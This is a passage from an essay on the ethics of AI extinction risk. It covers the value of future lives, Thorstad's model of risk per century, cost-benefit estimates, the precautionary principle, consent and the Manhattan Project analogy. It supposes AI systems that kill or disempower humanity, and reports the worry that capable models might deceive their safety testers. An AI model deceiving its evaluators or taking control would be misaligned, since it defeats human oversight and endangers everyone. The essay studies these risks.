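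On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering involved, since nobody would be left to miss humanity. On **further-loss views**, it is also bad because of what else would be lost, such as future happiness, unfinished scientific work, or the only beings known to be capable of acting for moral reasons. On **pro-extinctionist views**, a world without people would be better than one with them, though most people who hold such views think it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring it about.

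The three positions are easiest to compare using two imaginary superintelligences. One releases engineered pathogens and sends drones after the survivors. The other persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last person dies of old age about 120 years later.

| | Equivalence | Further loss | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | As bad as the deaths and suffering | Worse than that, because the future is lost too | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement |
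| AI persuades everyone not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | An improvement |
| The last 1% die after the other 99% | 80 million more deaths | Possibly the worst part of the catastrophe | More deaths, followed by an improvement |

Torres mostly favours an equivalence view and doubts the usual predictions of AI doom, but still supports measures to prevent extinction because of the suffering it could cause. People who knew that everyone was about to die might suffer in ways that victims of an ordinary disaster do not, since they could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on. A sudden attack by AI would spare them this dread. If it were also painless, a follower of Epicurus, who held that death does not harm the person who dies, might find little wrong with it. Most people, including most who hold equivalence views, would presumably take this as a reason to reject Epicurus's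 view.

One argument for pro-extinctionism comes from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. An empty world would then have something good about it and nothing bad. Other pro-extinctionists point to how much people actually suffer, or to the damage humans do to other species. None of this gives AI companies much of an excuse, because all but a fringe of pro-extinctionists oppose mass killing. But if human life is bad on balance, those who judge actions only by their results might seem forced to conclude that preventing millions of years of it outweighs even a horrible week of killing. They can avoid this conclusion by accepting that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the later benefits.

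### Bostrom's count of future lives

Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the loss of future lives would be enormous. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today.

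On these figures, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom also considers minds that run on computers and spread through space, which could raise the total to at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole.

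Bostrom doesn't defend the assumption that possible people count as much as actual ones, and people who hold equivalence views would reject it. On their view, failing to create a happy person deprives nobody of anything. His conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the numbers alone, because even 10¹⁶ possible people would add nothing to the badness of extinction if each counted for zero.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*, so a superintelligence that replaced us might count as a continuation of humanity. If it created vast numbers of happy artificial minds, much of the value that Bostrom wants to protect would survive, although eight billion people would have died. If it felt nothing and only proved theorems, the future happiness would be lost. Parfit's second group might see some value in the theorems, but probably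 not much if nobody was left to understand them. Bostrom notes that a species that took our place might lack the qualities we have reason to value. People who want to prevent "human extinction" may therefore disagree about whether AI descendants would be a catastrophe or a success.

On this view, what matters is how fully humanity achieves its potential, so permanently losing control to AI could be almost as bad as extinction, even if everyone lived comfortably afterwards.

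### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter and that governments should weigh outcomes by their probabilities. He argues that reducing the risk of extinction can still be less valuable when that risk is high, because a long future is then unlikely.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

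v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v, or only four centuries of human life.

Suppose people can cut this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century then rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r.

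With r at 20% and f at 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, so the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Surviving is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If the risk were 2% in every century, the same 10% cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving would be worth 50v, so the gain would again be 0.1v. Removing this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

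The model drastically lowers Bostrom's estimate. His 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last ten million centuries, but with a 20% risk of extinction each century, the chance of lasting even 50 is about one in 70,000. If a billion people live each century, the expected number of future lives is four billion, about half the number of people alive now.

The pessimist's case is weaker if we compare equal cuts in percentage points instead of equal fractions. Taking two points off a 20% risk gains 0.1v, while taking two points off a 2% risk removes it entirely and gains v. Switching to percentage points therefore doesn't help a pessimist who objects that comparing equal fractions is unfair because it is harder to cut a risk from 20% to 18% than from 2% to 1.8%.

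Assuming that later centuries will be better is not enough either. If the value of a century grows in proportion to how far in the future it is, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the 10% cut gains 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of that distance, the cut gains 4.5v. Thorstad also finds that cutting the risk by 10% in every century would gain only about 0.56v if every century had the same value.

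These small multiples of v make the objection look stronger against ordinary AI policy than it is. A gain of 0.1v is a tenth of the value of a century of human life, or roughly ten years of life for all of humanity, which would justify a great deal of regulation. The objection is much stronger against claims that tiny reductions in risk matter more than anything else. Reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

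### Whether the present is unusually dangerous

The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the name "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may have a very long future.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/0.001, or 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is now 20v instead of 0.1v. If the later risk is 1%, the gain is 2v. The size of the present risk also matters again. If this century's risk were 2% and the later risk 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain only 2v.

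The result also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The table gives the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk if every dangerous century carries a 20% risk.

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, a safe future is worth almost nothing in the calculation, because humanity is very unlikely to reach it. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead after that, should try hard to survive. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might sensibly spend the time enjoying themselves.

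Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly or far enough, even if humanity becomes wiser by acting as a single community. China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either. It might then take extinction up to seven times as seriously as they do, which is well short of the change needed.

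Another hope is that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption will matter less to them and survival will matter more. This hope rests on an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that treats consumption as the source of danger. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology, and that each country has an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others.

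Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth and could build spacecraft. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in six from all causes and one in ten thousand from natural causes, so even complete protection from natural risks would hardly change the total.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. An aligned superintelligence might prevent engineered pandemics, keep the peace between nuclear powers and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. If so, solving alignment this century could lead to a long and fairly safe future, and Bostrom's large numbers would regain much of their force. But if humanity survives only because governments ban superintelligence, the knowledge of how to build it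 remains and somebody might break the ban in any later century, which looks more like Thorstad's model of constant risk. Someone concerned mainly with future generations therefore has a reason to prefer a halt that ends when alignment is solved to a permanent one.

### What the deaths of living people can justify

The survival argument doesn't depend on counting future generations, because extinction would be extremely bad even for the people alive today. If AI killed all eight billion of them, that would be by far the largest loss of life in history. A 1% chance of this amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Whether expected deaths should decide what people do is a question about the duty premise.

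Shulman and Thornley use the methods that US agencies apply to road safety. Agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If the average person will pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such people will together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley consider a programme of research and safeguards against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

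The programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, with a 7% annual discount because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme pays for itself even if only they are counted. The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley call a low bar but don't defend in detail. If the programme achieved only half as much, it would fail this test. However, they believe the effect is about five times larger and that their other assumptions are cautious.

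A calculation for AI alone comes from the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. Jones's rough formula multiplies three numbers:

effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of a life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

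The first number means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, and the last is the value of a life divided by a person's yearly consumption. In most of the scenarios Jones tests, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. It isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how effective such spending would be, so the calculation supports a serious effort more firmly than any particular budget.

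So the interests of living people are enough to support the value premise for an AI that kills everyone, and to make a good case for much more safety research. But they don't support extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, which Bostrom counts as worth 100 million lives, would save 80 people on average if only the living matter. Shulman and Thornley say that Bostrom's kind of argument "overshoots" because it would require governments to impose enormous sacrifices on their citizens for almost no reduction in risk, which voters would not accept.

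The case for refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, also becomes much weaker. Refuges could preserve humanity's future but would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could still fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay for future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise about $1.65 billion a year.

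If only deaths mattered, extinction would not deserve special priority over disasters that leave survivors. Ord estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Someone concerned only with deaths therefore has a much stronger reason to spend money preventing nuclear war than someone concerned only with humanity's long-term future, who would shift some of that money to AI.

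The value premise also covers a permanent loss of control. If nobody dies in that outcome, defenders of the premise can't appeal to the deaths of living people. They would have to argue that people are worse off when they cannot govern themselves, or appeal to what later generations would lose. If superintelligence is 150 years away, it threatens nobody alive now, so a cost-benefit analysis limited to people alive now gives no reason to prevent the disaster. An equivalence view does give a reason, because it counts the deaths of whoever is alive when the catastrophe happens. Anyone who counts only people alive now must also give full weight to the cures those people would miss during a long delay.

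Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to future generations. Both policies would include the cheapest and most effective measures, and each further measure removes less risk than it would have alone. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, and an early-warning system halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point.

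This reasoning is less convincing for AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, cheap measures would achieve very little and only an expensive international halt would remove much of the risk. But they also put the danger so high that the interests of people alive today would alone justify a very costly remedy. Whether to count future people as well matters more to someone who puts the risk at one in a million. That risk amounts to 8,000 deaths on average if only living people count, and to ten billion lost lives on Bostrom's count.

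Public opinion is closer to the narrower case. According to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, most participants in the United States and China wanted governments to invest many more resources in preventing extinction, but ranked it alongside healthcare, poverty and education. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. The median participant thought preventing extinction should become the very highest priority only if its probability reached about 30%. Under that threshold, society would still put something else first at a one-in-four chance that everyone dies, which is hard to defend even if future generations count for nothing.

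## From a risk to a duty to act

People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether a chance of it obliges anyone to act. A duty follows only given a moral rule about how likely a disaster must be before people have to act, and how much they must give up to avoid it. Defenders of the survival argument can draw on four main rules: Hans Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity, maximising expected value, the precautionary principle, and a requirement of consent. Someone who rejects one rule may still have to accept the duty premise because of another.

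### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979. Its strictest rule, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, is that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action". *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) quotes a positive version, that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas adds that when forecasts conflict, people should listen to the ones that warn of catastrophe.

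These rules respond to a change in what people can do. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had already argued that modern technology requires a new approach to ethics. Older moral rules dealt with acts whose effects were mostly nearby and brief, but technology can now alter the whole planet, and its effects reach further than anyone can predict. Jonas therefore treats ignorance of the consequences as a reason for restraint.

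The imperative implies that nobody may build superintelligence while it might end humanity. It doesn't matter whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the AI experts' 3% is nearer the truth, because, as Guillaume explains, the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for Jonas. The imperative also covers a permanent loss of control better than any rule that counts deaths, because Jonas could deny that people who lived in comfort but no longer decided anything important had a "genuine human life".

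But the mere possibility of catastrophe is too low a bar. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) suggests that the chance from crossing a street is tiny but greater than one in 10³⁰. If Jonas's rule applied to every possibility, nobody could cross the street. A defender can limit the rule to realistic dangers, but then somebody has to judge how probable a danger is, which Jonas had hoped to avoid.

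The rule of heeding the gloomier forecast also gives no guidance when both choices could lead to disaster. Without advanced AI, for example, humanity might fail to stop an engineered pandemic. Jonas's wording helps a little, since staking humanity's existence is an act, and a government that declines to build superintelligence isn't obviously staking anything. But the rule then depends on a moral difference between causing a disaster and failing to prevent one, which many philosophers reject.

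Guillaume finds the foundations weak too. Jonas tried to establish by reason, without relying on religion, that nature has purposes, that life is good in itself, and that humans, as its highest product, have a duty to preserve it. Guillaume thinks he failed. But the prohibition can be defended without this metaphysics, because most people already believe that a gambler may bet her own savings but not her neighbours' lives.

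### Expected lives and expected cures

The expected-value rule requires people to choose the option that does the most good on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million lives on average. By this rule, people ought to make that reduction unless the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

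Under this rule, effort should be proportional to the danger. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, discusses a similar principle, that efforts to reduce the risks of AI should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Even small risks can then matter a good deal. Häggström calculates that an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

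But the rule counts benefits as well, and they can come out ahead. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient deciding on risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes drastically. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill them all at once or keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of disaster is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when:

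(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to about 33%.

The first result should make people suspicious of the rule, or at least of using life expectancy to measure the good. At a risk of 97%, the gamble offers a life expectancy of 42 years, but only because a 3% chance of 1,400 years makes up for near-certain death. Someone with children to bring up could accept the arithmetic and still refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that overriding their preferences would be paternalism. Bostrom's later models allow for delay and for the diminishing value of extra years of life. In a discussion of *Optimal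 Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

His calculation is still a problem for any argument that rests only on the eight million expected lives. Under the expected-value rule, people have a duty to reduce the risk only if the expected harm of doing so doesn't exceed the expected good. A defender of the survival argument who relies on this rule must either show that the cures will still arrive after a delay or give weight to future generations, whose existence a disaster would prevent.

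### Pascal's mugging and the charge of fanaticism

Expected-value reasoning also has trouble with tiny probabilities. Suppose one programme would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ future people. The first would save eight million of the people alive today on average. The second would save 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹², or 100 million, so it has the higher expected value, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if following it would mean giving up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a big enough one.

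The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces it to a blog post by Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal admits there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, an average gain of nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands it over.

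The trouble comes from letting the size of a promise make up for the lack of any reason to believe it. If Pascal had been ten thousand times more sceptical, the mugger could have promised ten thousand times as much. The paradoxes of infinity aren't involved, because all the numbers are finite.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with arguments about the future of humanity, which a stranger uses to suggest that a descendant of Pascal should buy him a pint. His argument needs only plausible claims about how long humanity might last and a minute chance that an everyday act affects it. Similar reasoning appears outside fiction. global dis:connect, a critic of the movement to prioritise the far future, quotes Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred billion times a billion lives. If that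 is right, hardly any ordinary good deed could matter as much.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this has problems too. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that fanaticism is hard to avoid because a series of reasonable steps can lead to it. Suppose someone who is certain to save a thousand lives can accept a 99% chance of saving a million instead. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by a thousand. After about 2,750 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. To avoid that result, the person has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the one before.

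Estimates of 1% to 50% are not so small that acting on them would be fanatical. People wear seat belts on ordinary journeys, where the chance of a fatal crash is far below one in a million, and nobody considers that fanatical. If the argument counts only the eight billion people now alive, its defenders also can't offset a lower probability by claiming that more lives are at stake. At a risk of one in ten billion, the expected number of deaths would be less than one, and the case for expensive action would disappear.

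But the case for acting depends on how much a given effort lowers the risk, and that may be tiny even when the risk is large. A single donor or engineer might change the chance of extinction by less than one in a billion. The EA Forum article compares such work to voting. If a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, the vote's expected benefit to them is $10,000 in total. This comparison seems right where many people's small contributions add up to a substantial effect, but it doesn't support an effort that would be useless however many people joined in.

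A high probability estimate can also be as baseless as a low one. In Pascal's mugging, Pascal names a probability only because the mugger presses him for one, and a researcher who writes "5%" on a survey may have no better reason. To differ from Pascal's mugging, the argument for acting on AI risk needs evidence about how AI systems behave and how well developers can control them. That evidence is enough to distinguish the two, even if nobody can say whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

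### The precautionary principle

Those who distrust the numbers often turn to precaution. MacLeod (2004), in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, lists nine wordings of the precautionary principle and finds that all of them call for steps to prevent possible harm in the face of uncertainty. They differ greatly in what those steps are. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, discusses three influential wordings:

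- The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- A European conference on the seas in 1994 declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is enough to stop it.
- The Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions before science has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

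The Rio wording is a good answer to a government that refuses to act on AI until someone has proved the danger. But it supports only cost-effective measures, so, as Clarke says, it is not a real alternative to weighing costs against benefits. The 1994 wording would stop the development of superintelligence at once. The effect of the Wingspread wording depends on the standard of proof. A company might have to show only that a model's expected benefits exceed its expected harms, or it might have to show that the model poses no risk at all, which no developer of any product could do.

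The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid too much, because regulation carries risks as well. Strict testing of a new drug protects patients from its side effects, but if the drug works, some people will die while they wait for it. If a small doubt about safety is enough to forbid releasing the drug, a small doubt about the safety of withholding it should be enough to forbid that too. For AI, such a principle forbids both building superintelligence and banning it. Clarke thinks people often miss this problem because they apply the principle to the danger they have in mind and forget to apply it to the precaution.

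The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed a narrower principle that avoids the contradiction. It relies on the maximin rule, which tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends B. Gardiner, following John Rawls, would use the rule only under three conditions:

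1. Nobody has reliable information about how probable the outcomes are.
2. The people choosing care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.

The outcomes must also be realistic, which excludes the case of the mugger. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says scholars on all sides agree that precaution is a response to realistic threats, not far-fetched ones.

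Extinction clearly meets the third condition. The first is less clear, because the experts' estimates narrow the range somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that these estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI helps to show that the first condition is met. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) uses their premise to argue that policymakers who can't quantify a non-trivial risk of catastrophe may choose the policy with the best worst case, and that AI is a prime example. He also thinks that the risk is less mysterious than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Machines already exceed people in narrow fields, some have already pursued the wrong goals, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. These precedents make the threat realistic, although they are too unlike superintelligence to give a probability.

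Gardiner's second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Someone in good health might not care much about living to 120, but a patient dying of an incurable cancer cares a great deal about what superintelligence could discover. Clarke concludes that Gardiner's version escapes the paradox but fits far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. It best fits milder demands, such as outside evaluators or a licence, because people would lose very little by accepting them. They would have more reason to care about what they lost under a ban that lasts for decades.

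*There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule, including Gardiner's, captures the essence of precaution. Worst-case reasoning can also apply when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Someone who gives bad outcomes this extra weight could know that the risk was exactly 3% and still refuse a gamble that looked good on average.

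The best reply to Sunstein is that extinction is total and irreversible, while a society that delays superintelligence by ten years can still build it afterward. The deaths during those ten years are irreversible too, but delay leaves others alive to correct the mistake. This difference gives people who favor precaution a way to choose between action and inaction. It supports a halt that can be lifted more strongly than a permanent ban, because under a permanent ban humanity might also die of something else. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both options, their worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. People then have to judge which option is more likely to lead to extinction, however poor their estimates are.

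Precaution is also easier to apply to a single release than to a slow decline. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* discusses the distinction between abrupt catastrophes and risks that accumulate. A regulator can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it is much harder to say which of thousands of sensible decisions to hand work over to software should have been stopped.

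### Whether everyone has to agree

A different complaint is that AI companies are risking other people's lives without asking them. Stuart Russell told a reporter in February 2026 that it is "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities play Russian roulette with every human being (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The complaint rests on the rule that nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their permission, even if the gamble is a good one. The main weakness of Bostrom's comparison with surgery is that a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however promising the operation.

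Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and her family. The passenger refuses, and the driver would wrong her by jumping anyway. Häggström notes that the driver at least asks first.

As it stands, the rule is too strict. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and airlines do the same to people whose houses they fly over. Häggström takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone affected has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. If they don't, some people will face risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

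Driving seems acceptable for reasons that mostly don't carry over to superintelligence. Any one driver imposes only a tiny risk on any one pedestrian. Most people benefit from traffic, if only because lorries bring their food. Voters can also remove the legislators who set the speed limits. A 5% chance that everyone dies is a much larger risk, and as of 2026 no legislature had approved it. The benefits of AI might be shared as widely as those of traffic, depending on what companies and governments do with it.

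People also disagree about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not disclose his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each product separately. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

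One person's figure can't determine how much risk eight billion people must accept. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority can't consent on behalf of a minority in the way that a patient consents to surgery, and young children can't consent at all. But a vote would at least give the decision the same kind of legitimacy as other dangerous public decisions, such as building nuclear power stations.

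An opponent can use the same argument to object that the dying never agreed to a ban that keeps cures from them. This complaint is fair, since a ban actively stops other people from helping them. Still, a patient who needs a medicine has no right to have it made in a way that might kill the whole town. The complaint is stronger if the chance of killing the town is one in a billion, so the consent rule also has to take probabilities into account.

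### The bomb that might have ignited the air

People have faced this kind of choice at least once before. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström writes that the participants thought this improbable but had three of them investigate further because so much was at stake. The three reported that ignition was very unlikely, but also that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was "highly desirable". The project exploded its first bomb in July 1945, and physicists now know that the explosion couldn't have ignited the atmosphere.

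The report's closing sentence shows that some of the experts still thought the question deserved more work a year after the explosion. Since the report is dated 1946, the sentence can't show exactly what the people in charge had read before the test. Häggström compares it with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and that more research was needed.

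The good outcome doesn't show that the test was permissible. A driver who speeds through a red light with his eyes shut does wrong even if the junction is empty. Whether the physicists did wrong depends on how small the risk was on the evidence they had, and on what they stood to gain. The strict consent rule required them to get permission from everyone on Earth, including the enemy. That would have made even a one-in-a-trillion risk impermissible, which is hard to believe. But if the evidence had left a 1% risk, hardly any military advantage could have justified the test, and wartime secrecy would not have excused it.

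The physicists had one advantage over AI developers, because they could use physics they largely understood to calculate how atomic nuclei would react. Häggström argues that the safety tests companies run on AI models can't give similar assurance. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive its testers. A model good enough at manipulation could also endanger the staff testing it. If he is right, a company with the burden of proving that superintelligence is safe can't yet meet it.

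### Who has to act, and at what cost

Even if someone ought to reduce the risk, it doesn't follow that everyone must. Developers have the most direct duty, because they create the danger. Bove reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but can't do so alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This excuses a company for failing to stop the race, which no single company can do, but is a poor reason for taking part. A company can always fulfil a duty not to endanger people by leaving the industry. If its duty is instead to make the total risk as low as possible, it might do better to stay and be more careful than its rivals, which is roughly how Anthropic defends itself. Häggström replies that the prospect of someone else building the technology anyway may explain a company's behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

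Developers' self-interest is also a reason not to leave the decision to them, even if they are careful. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. An ageing executive who cares only about living longer risks little for a chance at perhaps centuries more life, but the same gamble puts humanity's whole future at stake.

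States can bind all the competitors at once, and protecting citizens from being killed is one of the few tasks that nearly every political theory assigns to them. That is why Russell places the responsibility on world leaders acting together, in an interview that Courthouse News published. The duty is heaviest for the governments that can do most. Häggström would start with the United States, where the leading companies are, and follow quickly with binding international agreements. Even a small country with no AI industry, which can hardly have a duty to stop the race, can have a duty to support a treaty.

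Citizens have a smaller share of the duty. Häggström thinks a silent majority, at least in the West, already wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, and that mobilising it could put pressure on companies and legislators. A nurse who votes with AI in mind and writes to her representative has probably done her part. The duty premise doesn't require her to give up nursing to campaign.

Of the four rules, only Jonas's makes the duty absolute, and an absolute duty can defeat its own purpose. Suppose that an asteroid has a 90% chance of wiping out humanity in ten years, and that only a superintelligence with a 10% chance of doing the same could deflect it. A rule that never allowed anyone to stake humanity's existence would forbid building the superintelligence, even though it was humanity's best hope of survival. More plausibly, the duty is very strong, but a large enough reduction in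 other dangers can outweigh it. The prospect of curing fatal diseases might also outweigh the duty if the risk was small and the people exposed to it had some real say. It is much harder to see how a company's profits or a few months' lead over a rival could justify even a 1% chance that everyone dies.

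## Why act now instead of waiting for evidence

The urgency premise is that waiting for better evidence about the danger from AI may forfeit the chance to act. It combines three claims: the danger is near, nobody could undo the failure, and preparation is slow. Without this premise, someone could accept a duty to reduce the risk and still put off acting, just as a homeowner can reasonably wait until spring to replace a worn roof. A government, for example, might want to find out first whether the danger from superintelligence is real.

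Urgency depends on the gap between the time until a danger arrives and the time needed to prepare for it. If a danger arrives in twelve years and preparation takes ten, people have two years to decide. If it arrives in five years and preparation takes one, they have four, so the nearer danger is less urgent. To refute the premise, a critic who shows that superintelligence is twenty years away must also show that a workable treaty, or a reliable method of alignment, would take less time than that.

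Extinction is irreversible by definition. It is harder to show that a loss of control would be irreversible, because people who had lost control might not know whether they could regain it. If they could, acting late would cause serious but recoverable harm.

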